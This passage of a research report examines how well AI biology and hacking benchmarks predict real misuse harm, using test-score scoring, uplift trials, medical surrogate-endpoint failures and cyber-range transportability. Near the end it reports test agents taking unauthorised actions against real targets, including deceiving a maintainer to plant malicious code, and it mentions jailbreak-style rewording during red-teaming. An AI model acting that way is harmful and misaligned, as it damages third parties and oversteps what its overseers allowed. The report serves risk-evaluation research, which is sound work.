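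The scoring rule also affects how large the gap between models and experts looks. On the VCT, a test-taker earns a point only by selecting every correct option and no wrong ones. Suppose each question had five statements to judge independently. An expert who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judged 91% correctly would score about 62%. The model would score nearly three times as high as the expert, even though its advice on any single point is only moderately more likely to be right.

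Readers can allow for problems like these only if developers describe their baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, recommends that they report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of them.

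### When a question is harder for one group

Even with a large, motivated and representative panel, the same question can test different things in people and in models. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes a 1979 definition under which a question is unbiased if people of equal ability have an equal chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. A question that fails this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF). In item response theory, the log-odds of a correct answer might be θ − b for a person and θ − b − d for a model, where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty for people, and d is its extra difficulty for models.

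Suppose a test has 20 questions whose answers are in published papers and 20 whose answers people normally learn by doing lab work, such as what a failing cell culture looks like.

| | Published answers | Bench experience | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Model | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The published-answer questions are 2.6 units of log-odds easier for the model than for the virologist, and the bench questions are 2.2 units harder. An analyst who looked only at their total scores, which are equal, would miss this difference and give both the same θ. If growing a virus depends mostly on bench judgement, a novice who relies on this model will get the right advice 30% of the time, compared with 80% from the virologist.

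Questions that test practical skill aren't always easy to tell apart from questions that test recall. A virologist might know the answer to a troubleshooting question only from years of failed experiments, while a model might have been trained on a forum post about the same problem. The question would then measure practical skill in the virologist and recall in the model. Someone could write the question specifically to test practical skill without knowing that the post exists.

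Direct comparisons of people and models are scarce, but there is closely related research on using language models in place of human test-takers, which test developers hope will let them estimate how hard a question is without recruiting people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that simulated test-takers can rank questions by difficulty in roughly the right order but often get the difficulty values wrong. In one case, the typical error was 1.9 on questions whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. An error of that size would turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 87% or 13%. The study also cites work on a Brazilian school examination with 1,031 questions, in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

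DIF is common even when the same AI models take two versions of a test. Dhar and colleagues compared translated questions with the English originals and found DIF in 48% of mathematics questions and 32% of general knowledge questions. In the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average. Translation changes only the wording, whereas people and models learn in very different ways, so it would be surprising if DIF between people and models were smaller.

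A DIF analysis can find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it can't show that the whole test favours models. If d were −1 for every question, models would look like test-takers with 1 unit more ability. Analysts therefore need some questions they can assume are equally hard for both groups, and there is no obvious set. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a difference between human and model averages until they have shown that the test works the same way in both. Personality questionnaires written for humans often fail far more basic checks when given to models, because models' answers cluster by the direction in which an item is scored rather than by trait.

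The usual statistics may not work well for this purpose either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that developers release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than the human population. An analysis of last year's models might not apply to this year's.

The VCT has too few human answers for a question-by-question analysis. If 36 experts each answered 30 of the 322 questions, each question would have only three or four human answers. It would be more practical to sort the questions into a few types, such as those with and without a published answer, and compare people's and models' averages on each type. SecureBio has addressed one possible source of DIF by writing VCT-v2, which makes it harder to find the answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions.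 That is decent evidence that shortcuts don't explain most of its lead, but it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from recall and how much from practical skill.

### Replacing an expert or helping a novice

Whether a model can do a task itself is a different question from whether someone can do it with the model's help. For hacking, the model's own ability is often what matters, since an AI agent can carry out most of an attack through a computer. In biology, somebody still has to handle the cells and equipment. A virologist who scores 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can still run a laboratory, because they have skills that the test doesn't cover. A model with a much higher score may lack those skills, and so may the person using it.

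The effect of assistance is

uplift = p(X | person with the model) − p(X | person without the model)

A test of the model alone measures neither term, so researchers need uplift studies to estimate them.

According to Hindustan Times, novices with language models scored 28% on the VCT, while the latest models alone scored 55–61%. Part of the gap arises because the novices used older models, including o3. But o3 alone scored 43.8%, so a novice who copied its answers could have expected to do better than 28%. In the laboratory trial, where novices also had to do the physical work, access to AI made no significant difference.

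Better-informed users might gain more than novices. Suppose a virologist has a 22% chance of answering a question correctly, o3 has a 44% chance, and their mistakes are independent. If the virologist could always recognise which answer was right, the pair would score 56%. If the virologist chose the wrong answer too often, the pair could do worse than either alone. The pair's score depends on the virologist's judgement, which the model's score doesn't measure.

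SecureBio's virologists reached a similar view after about 22 hours of conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The models' answers on dangerous topics tended to be general and leave out practical details. The virologists thought this would probably limit how much the models could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from the models' advice on research direction. This was their impression of two models with safeguards, and a trial with experienced participants could test it.

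### Saying who the attacker is

A trial also needs participants who resemble the attackers of concern, and developers are often vague about who those attackers are. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attackers at all. Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

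Zhang proposes that evaluators fill in a profile with six attributes before testing: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, some of them based on records of real attacks. For example, the second of the five levels for money has an upper limit of $50,000, and nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than that in today's money.

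One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. Another is a criminal group of five that has at least $50,000 and some technical skill but wants to be paid within a week. A model that fills gaps in basic knowledge would help the group much more than the microbiologist. Zhang suggests testing the microbiologist's case with planning tasks and expert participants, and the group's case with several linked sessions of research on a target.

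Testers can also use a profile of the attacker to make choices that otherwise look arbitrary. If the attacker can only type into a chat window, testers should try to get past refusals by rewording prompts, and if the attacker can retrain models, testers should also retrain the model. The attacker's time and money determine whether five or a hundred attempts at a task is the fairer test. Testers can give the model any information the attacker would already have, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need help.

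Evaluators could disagree about which level fits an attacker. Zhang places the microbiologist at the second level of AI skill, which is for people who run their own copy of a model. But the description is of someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first level. This matters because someone who runs their own copy can use an open model without the developer's monitoring. Asking several evaluators to profile the same attackers independently would show how consistently they apply the levels. Evaluators would also have to choose which profiles to test, since the six attributes allow 12,500 combinations.

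## When a good test score fails to predict the outcome

Even a trial whose participants resemble real attackers measures only a step toward harm, such as whether they finish a laboratory task. A benchmark score is even further from harm. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a quick or cheap measurement that they use in place of the outcome that matters. They have learned from fatal mistakes that a treatment can improve the surrogate while making patients more likely to die.

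### Irregular heartbeats and HDL cholesterol

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. Its researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

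The reason has not been settled, but the most likely one is that the drugs also slowed the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, by blocking sodium channels. By the time a slow signal has travelled around a patch of damaged tissue, the tissue behind it may have recovered, which lets the signal keep circling. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, give this as a possible mechanism and add that poor blood supply and a build-up of the drug may have contributed.

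The main trial of the drug torcetrapib, reviewed in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019), randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take a statin with either torcetrapib or a placebo. Torcetrapib lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25% and raised HDL by 72%. HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have less heart disease. The researchers stopped the trial early because 93 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the placebo group.

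Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. Many researchers blame these side effects for the deaths, but the evidence is mixed. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than those with smaller rises. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the side effects would have had to cancel a large expected benefit as well as cause the extra deaths, which seems unlikely. Later trials of similar drugs support this doubt.

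| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Heart attacks, strokes and related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | 6.2%, against 5.0% without it |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about +25% | 8.3%, against 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | 12.9%, against 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | about +100% | 9% fewer than without it |

Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib raised HDL without helping patients. Armitage and colleagues also cite evidence that gene variants that raise HDL without reducing apolipoprotein B, a protein on the harmful cholesterol particles, don't lower the risk of heart disease. High HDL was therefore probably more a sign of good health than a cause of it, and anacetrapib's small benefit probably came from lowering other cholesterol. Torcetrapib seems to have failed both because raising HDL didn't protect patients and because the drug separately harmed them.

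### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

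p(Y | S, T) = p(Y | S)

The main condition for a valid surrogate is that once we know its value for a patient, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help predict their outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and when a treatment changes the surrogate, the average risk must change too. Extra heartbeats can't have met the main condition in CAST. If they had, patients with fewer extra beats would have been safer whichever pill they took, and the drugs would have reduced deaths by reducing extra beats.

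*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One reason, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, is that a single trial rarely has enough patients to check the main condition. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria may not cause the outcome, because the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. Comparing patients who happen to have the same HDL level is different from setting that level in an experiment.

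The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this can happen even when surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

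- In each treatment group, people with a higher surrogate do at least as well as people with a lower one.
- The treatment makes people at least as likely to exceed any given level of the surrogate.
- Among people with the same surrogate, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

CAST violated the third condition. Researchers can't check that condition without outcome data for the treatment, which they were hoping to avoid collecting.

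An AI model can produce the same paradox. In an invented example, attackers succeed 5% of the time with the current version of a model, and each extra unit of ability adds 0.9 to their log-odds. The developer releases a version with 0.5 units more ability, so an analyst predicts a success rate of 7.6%. But the new version also has better safeguards, which lower the log-odds by 1, so the actual rate falls to 2.9%. The analyst would avoid this mistake by using a risk model with a separate factor for access.

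The opposite mistake, assuming that harm hasn't risen because the score hasn't, is more dangerous. A developer might leave a hacking agent's underlying model unchanged but add a simple interface that lets untrained people run the agent. Successful attacks would increase while the benchmark score stayed the same.

Correlation across AI models therefore can't show that raising a score would raise harm. Over the past few years, newer models have scored higher on most tests while also becoming cheaper, easier to use and more familiar to criminals. Any of these changes could raise the number of successful attacks. Training on tasks like those in the benchmark could also raise a score without giving attackers anything new. In the HDL trials, too, a real correlation across patients didn't predict the effect of an intervention.

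### Comparing whole trials

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by treating each trial as one data point. They record the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, then check whether larger effects on one go with larger effects on the other. If they do, the surrogate can help predict how the next similar treatment will affect the outcome. R² measures the strength of the relationship, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The four HDL drugs are too few for a reliable R², but evacetrapib raised HDL the most and had almost no effect on patients' outcomes.

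*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to AI products. A company that changes a prompt or swaps a model can evaluate the change offline or run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version. Schultzberg asks when the offline evaluation is enough and distinguishes four levels of validity.

| Level | What evaluators compare | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
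| Output | An automatic grader's verdicts and human verdicts | Whether the grader recognises a good answer |
| Cross-system | Different AI models' scores and people's preferences | Whether the test ranks models as people do |
| Unit | The surrogate and the outcome for each user in one trial | Whether a change affects users only through the surrogate |
| Trial | The effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Whether changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more |

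Evaluators usually check the first two levels, but the decision to release a change depends on the fourth.

Validity at the unit level doesn't guarantee validity at the trial level, or vice versa. Schultzberg proves this with two constructed cases. In the first, every change raises the score by 1 or 2 and affects users only through the surrogate, as Prentice's criterion requires. But half of the changes improve the outcome by 1 and half worsen it by 1, regardless of the gain in score, so the gain doesn't help predict whether a change is good. In the second, each change has the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so its effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. Prentice's criterion still fails because each user's surrogate is a noisy measurement, and knowing which version the user had would improve the prediction of that user's outcome.

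Noise makes a useful test look weak. The earlier calculation of attenuation concerned the slope of a line, which only noise in the score flattens. R² falls with noise in either measurement:

observed R² = reliability of score effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

Reliability here is the share of the measured variance between changes that comes from true effects. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.8. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a company knows how noisy its measurements are, it can subtract the noise variances and estimate the true R². Even with a true R² of 0.6, a company that accepts at most a 10% risk of choosing wrongly could decide only about a fifth of its changes from the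 evaluation alone and would have to run A/B tests for the rest.

An automatic grader can also change the sign of a measured effect. In Schultzberg's example, the grader marks 90% of good answers from the old version as good but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new one has an unfamiliar style. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of A/B tests by a news website. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly reliable, at 0.93 and 0.74, but the R² after correcting for noise was only 0.023. To meet the 10% limit, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This is unsurprising, since a clear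 headline can remove the reason to click. The result shows that a precise test can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't designed to measure, but not that AI evaluations generally fail.

The choice of which changes to combine also affects how well a score appears to predict an outcome. Schultzberg describes two groups of changes, neither of which shows any relationship between score and outcome. The average effect on both score and outcome is −3 in one group and +3 in the other. Combining the groups gives an R² of 0.81, which comes entirely from the difference between them. Schultzberg calls comparisons of benchmarks across AI models the extreme case of this error, because the models differ so much in capability.

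This objection affects some uses of a risk model more than others. An analyst who wants to know how much harm the next generation of models will add can reasonably compare past generations. But if a developer retrains a model to remove dangerous knowledge and its score falls by ten points, comparing generations is a poor guide to how much safer it has become. Doctors have faced a similar problem with CAST, a trial that enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors applied the trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

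### High benchmark scores in a real laboratory

The laboratory trial that forecasters tried to predict compares benchmark scores with something closer to harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues chose leading AI models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and used them without safety classifiers. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus.

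Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

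Of the nine people who finished, four were in the AI group. The chance of that split is about 25% if AI made no difference and about 10.5% if AI doubled the odds of success. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.4 in favour of no difference, which is weak evidence. An analyst who had considered the two possibilities equally likely beforehand would still give the doubling a 29% chance, so it was reasonable for the typical forecaster not to change their estimate of the risk.

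Other measurements from the trial look more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

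The difficulty with DNA suggests one reason why benchmark scores didn't predict the outcome. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so although the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, it was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell culture task.

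The trial is also old by AI standards, since most of its models came out before July 2025 and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate what newer models would add. Nor can those models' higher scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, because high scores in 2025 didn't lead to a clear increase in completed work.

Faster progress through early steps may not produce more finished work if something else is the bottleneck. For example, a software team might write 100 code changes a month and have reviewers who can check 120. If an AI tool lets the team write 200, the number of finished changes rises by only 20%. A test of coding speed would predict finished work well until the reviewers reached their limit, and not at all after that. Schultzberg's method assumes a straight-line relationship, so it would miss such a limit unless some of the past changes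 had reached it.

### What a record of paired effects would need

To validate a misuse benchmark at the trial level, researchers would need to measure, for many changes in AI, how much each change raised the test score and how much it raised harm. The laboratory trial provides at most one such pair of measurements, which isn't enough to tell whether the relationship is stable or peculiar to that case.

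The changes would have to be comparable with one another and with the change the analyst wants to predict. Researchers should therefore decide which changes to group together before seeing the results. They should also measure the score and the outcome on separate data, because shared errors look like a real relationship. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 raised the average estimate of R² to 0.98, when the true value was 0.6.

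The record of test scores and outcomes should also include AI models with low scores, even though researchers have less reason to run expensive trials on them. Schultzberg shows that when a record contains only changes that passed an earlier test, the relationship between test results and outcomes can look perfect, because the correction for noise subtracts more variation than is left after that selection.

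Rare outcomes are the biggest obstacle. Suppose that criminals successfully attack 1,000 companies a quarter, and that new AI models typically raise or lower this number by 5%. The true effects have a variance of 2,500. Chance adds a variance of about 2,000 to the difference between two quarters, so the reliability, meaning the true effects' share of the total variance, is 0.56. If there were only ten attacks a quarter, the same 5% shift would have a variance of 0.25, the noise would have a variance of 20, and the reliability would be 0.012.

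| Successful attacks per quarter | Reliability | Observed R² if the true value is 0.6 | AI releases needed to detect the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.33 | about 20 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.007 | more than 1,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers measure the effect on the score perfectly and that nothing except the new AI model changes between quarters. For engineered epidemics, the record would probably contain no events.

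Safeguards also make it harder to check whether high scores predict harm. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, changes that greatly raised the score stopped helping users. A company that released every high-scoring change without an A/B test made the wrong choice 31% of the time, although it aimed for at most 10%. It still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Also testing a random 40% of the high-scoring changes revealed it in 96% of runs. Similarly, if developers put strong safeguards on every high-scoring AI model, researchers can't observe how much harm those models would do without them. But nobody could responsibly release a random selection of dangerous models without safeguards to find out.

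Researchers have to use outcomes that lie between the test and the harm. In biology, these could include how many steps of a harmless procedure novices complete, how long they take, and how many attempts they need. In hacking, researchers could measure how often people produce a working exploit for an isolated copy of real software. These outcomes happen often enough to measure in a trial of ordinary size, and researchers can randomly assign access to AI.

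Each of these outcomes is also a surrogate. In the laboratory trial, anyone who had measured only cell culture would have concluded that AI probably helps, but the advantage didn't extend to the full set of core tasks. Completing the core tasks also falls short of making a weapon, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An intermediate outcome is most useful if it covers the step where most attackers would otherwise fail, because improvements elsewhere may make little difference.

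A single trial could produce several pairs of benchmark scores and trial results by randomly assigning novices to one of four or five AI models with very different scores, or to no AI. If novices with the higher-scoring models completed more of the work, that would be much better evidence for the benchmark than a single comparison between AI and the internet. The estimates would share a control group, so their errors would be correlated, and the analysis would have to allow for this. Researchers would also need a separate trial with experienced participants.

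## Carrying laboratory results over to real attacks

A laboratory trial measures how often people succeed under the conditions its designers chose. Real attackers face different targets, use different equipment, and have more to lose. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a result transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new setting by combining the original experiment's data with observations from that setting, without repeating the experiment.

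### Reweighting a test result

Their method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. The analyst marks every quantity that might work differently in the two settings and assumes that the rest work the same way in both. In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The analyst marks age but not the outcome, and so assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The effect in New York is then the average of the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by each group's share of New York's population.

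For attacks, with types of target in place of age groups, the formula is

p*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of p(y | do(x), z) × p*(z)

Here y is a successful attack, z is the type of target, and do(x) means that researchers gave attackers the AI model rather than observing people who chose to use it. The star marks probabilities for real attacks, so p(y | do(x), z) is the success rate in the test against each type of target, and p*(z) is the share of real attacks aimed at that type. The table gives an invented example.

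| Target | Success rate | Share of test targets | Share of field targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Defended | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | | 52% | 32% |

The attackers succeeded against 52% of the test targets but would succeed only 32% of the time in the field. The field estimate is also less precise. If the test had 50 targets, only ten were defended, and reweighting raises the standard error from about 7 percentage points to about 9.

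The calculation goes wrong if z is only a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the analyst classes targets as defended if they have antivirus software, but attackers fail mainly when someone is watching for alerts. Every target with antivirus software has someone watching in the test, but only half do in the field. The true field rate is then 46%, but reweighting by antivirus software still gives 32%. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a stand-in for age.

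The weights must describe the attacks that people would make with the AI model, because having the model may change whom they attack. If it helped criminals find undefended targets and raised the share of attacks on them from 30% to 60%, the field rate would rise from 32% to 44%. Weights taken from public records can be wrong because successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to become known. Of every 100 field attacks in the table's example, 18 are successes against undefended targets and 14 are successes against defended ones. Someone who saw only those 32 successes would think that 56% of targets were undefended and would estimate the field rate at 42.5%.

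### A test without defended targets

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every type of target that matters in the field also appears in the test. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives a medical example where researchers can't apply results from people with a body mass index above 35 to people at risk of obesity.

Cyber ranges often lack this overlap. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

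If the test in the example had contained only undefended targets, its result would have been 60%. Attacks on undefended targets would contribute 18 points to the field rate, and attacks on defended ones could contribute from 0 to 70 points, so the field rate could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. More tests on undefended targets would hardly narrow that range.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, compare three ways to apply a trial's results to a population that includes people missing from the trial. They took a trial of two ways of offering tests for sexually transmitted infections, removed all the women, and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. An analyst can estimate the effect only for men, assume that women respond as men do, or shift the women's predicted log-odds by an amount based on outside knowledge.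 The first two methods overestimated the benefit because the more effective option had helped men more than women. The third came close to the right answer when the outside knowledge was accurate and overestimated the benefit when it was wrong. Zivich and colleagues point out that the first two methods are the same as the third with the shift fixed at zero.

When they assumed no knowledge of the shift's direction, they used a trapezoid-shaped distribution. All values from −1 to 1 were equally likely, and the probability fell to zero at −2 and 2. Defences rarely help an attacker, so an analyst might assume that they lower the log-odds by 1 to 3, with the probability falling to zero at 0 and 4. Attackers would then succeed against defended targets about 20% of the time on average, and the average field rate would again be 32%. Only 18 of those 32 percentage points would come from the test,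 and the other 14 would come from the trapezoid, which allows field rates from 20% to 60%. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) makes a similar split, using ordinary weighting for well-represented groups and adding assumptions for groups that the study hardly includes or leaves out.

### What the field shift covers

The field shift, t, expresses the remaining differences as one number. It is the log-odds of success under test conditions minus the log-odds of success in the field, for the same attackers with the same AI model. In the first example, the drop from 52% to 32% gives a t of 0.83. A negative t would mean the test is harder than a real attack. Analysts couldn't separate t from the elicitation gap g even with a record of real attacks, so they have to decide beforehand which differences each one covers.

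| Difference from the test | Effect on field success | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Lowers it | t |
| Detection that costs the attacker something | Lowers it | t, or attempts per year |
| Unknown targets | Lowers it for a fixed target, may raise it if attackers can choose | t |
| No supplied materials | Lowers it | t, or a separate step |
| More time | Raises it | t for calendar time, g for computing |
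| Safeguards on the AI model | Lower it | The factor for access |
| Less skilled operators | Lower it | g |

The most direct measurements are of how defenders affect attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack simulated networks, with and without AI agents defending them, and counted the hidden flags it captured.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
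|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine in the larger network made little difference (a log-odds shift between −0.15 and 0.29), because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. Defending every machine gives a shift of about 4.8 if we add half a flag to each count to keep the log-odds finite. That number is very rough, since blocking a single entry point can keep the attacker from capturing any flags. The study's abstract gives attackers' success against defenders as 0–55%, which doesn't match the 60–70% they achieved when only one machine was defended.

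The complete victories probably exaggerate what defenders can do. On the larger network, the defending agents made every server unreachable, but a real company can't cut its customers off from its website. Results were mixed on a more realistic corporate network, even though the defending agent had a 30-minute head start. Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% as defender, but a smaller model didn't reduce it at all, partly because it locked itself out. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplied this network.

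Detection can hurt attackers even when it comes too late to stop them. A group that loses its servers and tools may need weeks to replace them, which reduces its attempts per year rather than its chance of success in each one. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because, according to *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), existing evaluations often overlook how attackers hide and keep their access to a system. Attackers can also rehearse, which makes a real attack easier than a test with one attempt. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used about a dozen AI agents to try out malware against three security products before deploying ransomware.

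The designers of a cyber range build in a route to the goal, so a model never wastes effort on a target with no usable flaw. AISI's ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. If a risk model has a separate step for gaining access, t should not also account for that difference. But criminals who don't care which company pays them can abandon difficult targets and try others, an advantage that the test doesn't include.

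AI models can find flaws that nobody planted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents tested the security of a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. Staff at AISI used several AI models to search a staging copy of their own research platform and found a previously unknown fault that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Neither case shows how often criminals would succeed, and criminals attacking the AISI platform wouldn't have the staff's knowledge of it.

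Researchers gave the novices in the 2025 biology trial a laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without arousing suspicion, and the trial doesn't show how many people would fail at that. But a patient attacker could keep trying for years, far longer than the trial's 39 sessions. The token budget in hacking tests is a similar limit, but its effect is already included in g.

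The importance of operator skill in hacking has changed quickly. In an earlier RAND study, people with 2025 chatbots did not do significantly better than people without them, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises in eight hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with 2026 models solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so this wasn't a trial with novices. Still, a penalty for unskilled operators based on the 2025 results would now be much too large for exercises like these.

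### What real incidents can show

Field evidence could replace some of these assumptions. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is a large part of what cyber ranges test. Those 54 had higher risk scores than average, so range results may be most relevant to a small but dangerous group of attackers.

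The study can't be used to estimate a success rate, because it covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If Anthropic was twice as likely to catch and document people who used AI inside a network as it was others, their true share would be about 3.4%. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, but better detection may explain part of the increase. The ratings measure how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues state that the ratings don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

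In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. An AI agent explored the networks and chose its next moves, while people set the goals and directed the final theft of data. The campaign shows that agents can succeed outside simulations, at least when capable people direct them. How often they succeed is unclear, because nobody knows how many other groups tried something similar and failed.

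If ten groups each had a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 65%. If a thousand groups each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 63%. One known success barely distinguishes between these possibilities, even though the success rates differ by 4.7 in log-odds.

In 2026, some AI agents acted against real targets while researchers were testing them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of hacking exercises in which the agents had internet access. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the maintainer, who refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents that year.

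Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates measure how often agents went beyond the exercise, not how often real attacks succeed. They also come from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to complete as intended. The runs weren't independent either, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Someone who became suspicious stopped the most serious attempt, and AISI's ranges are less realistic because they contain no such person.

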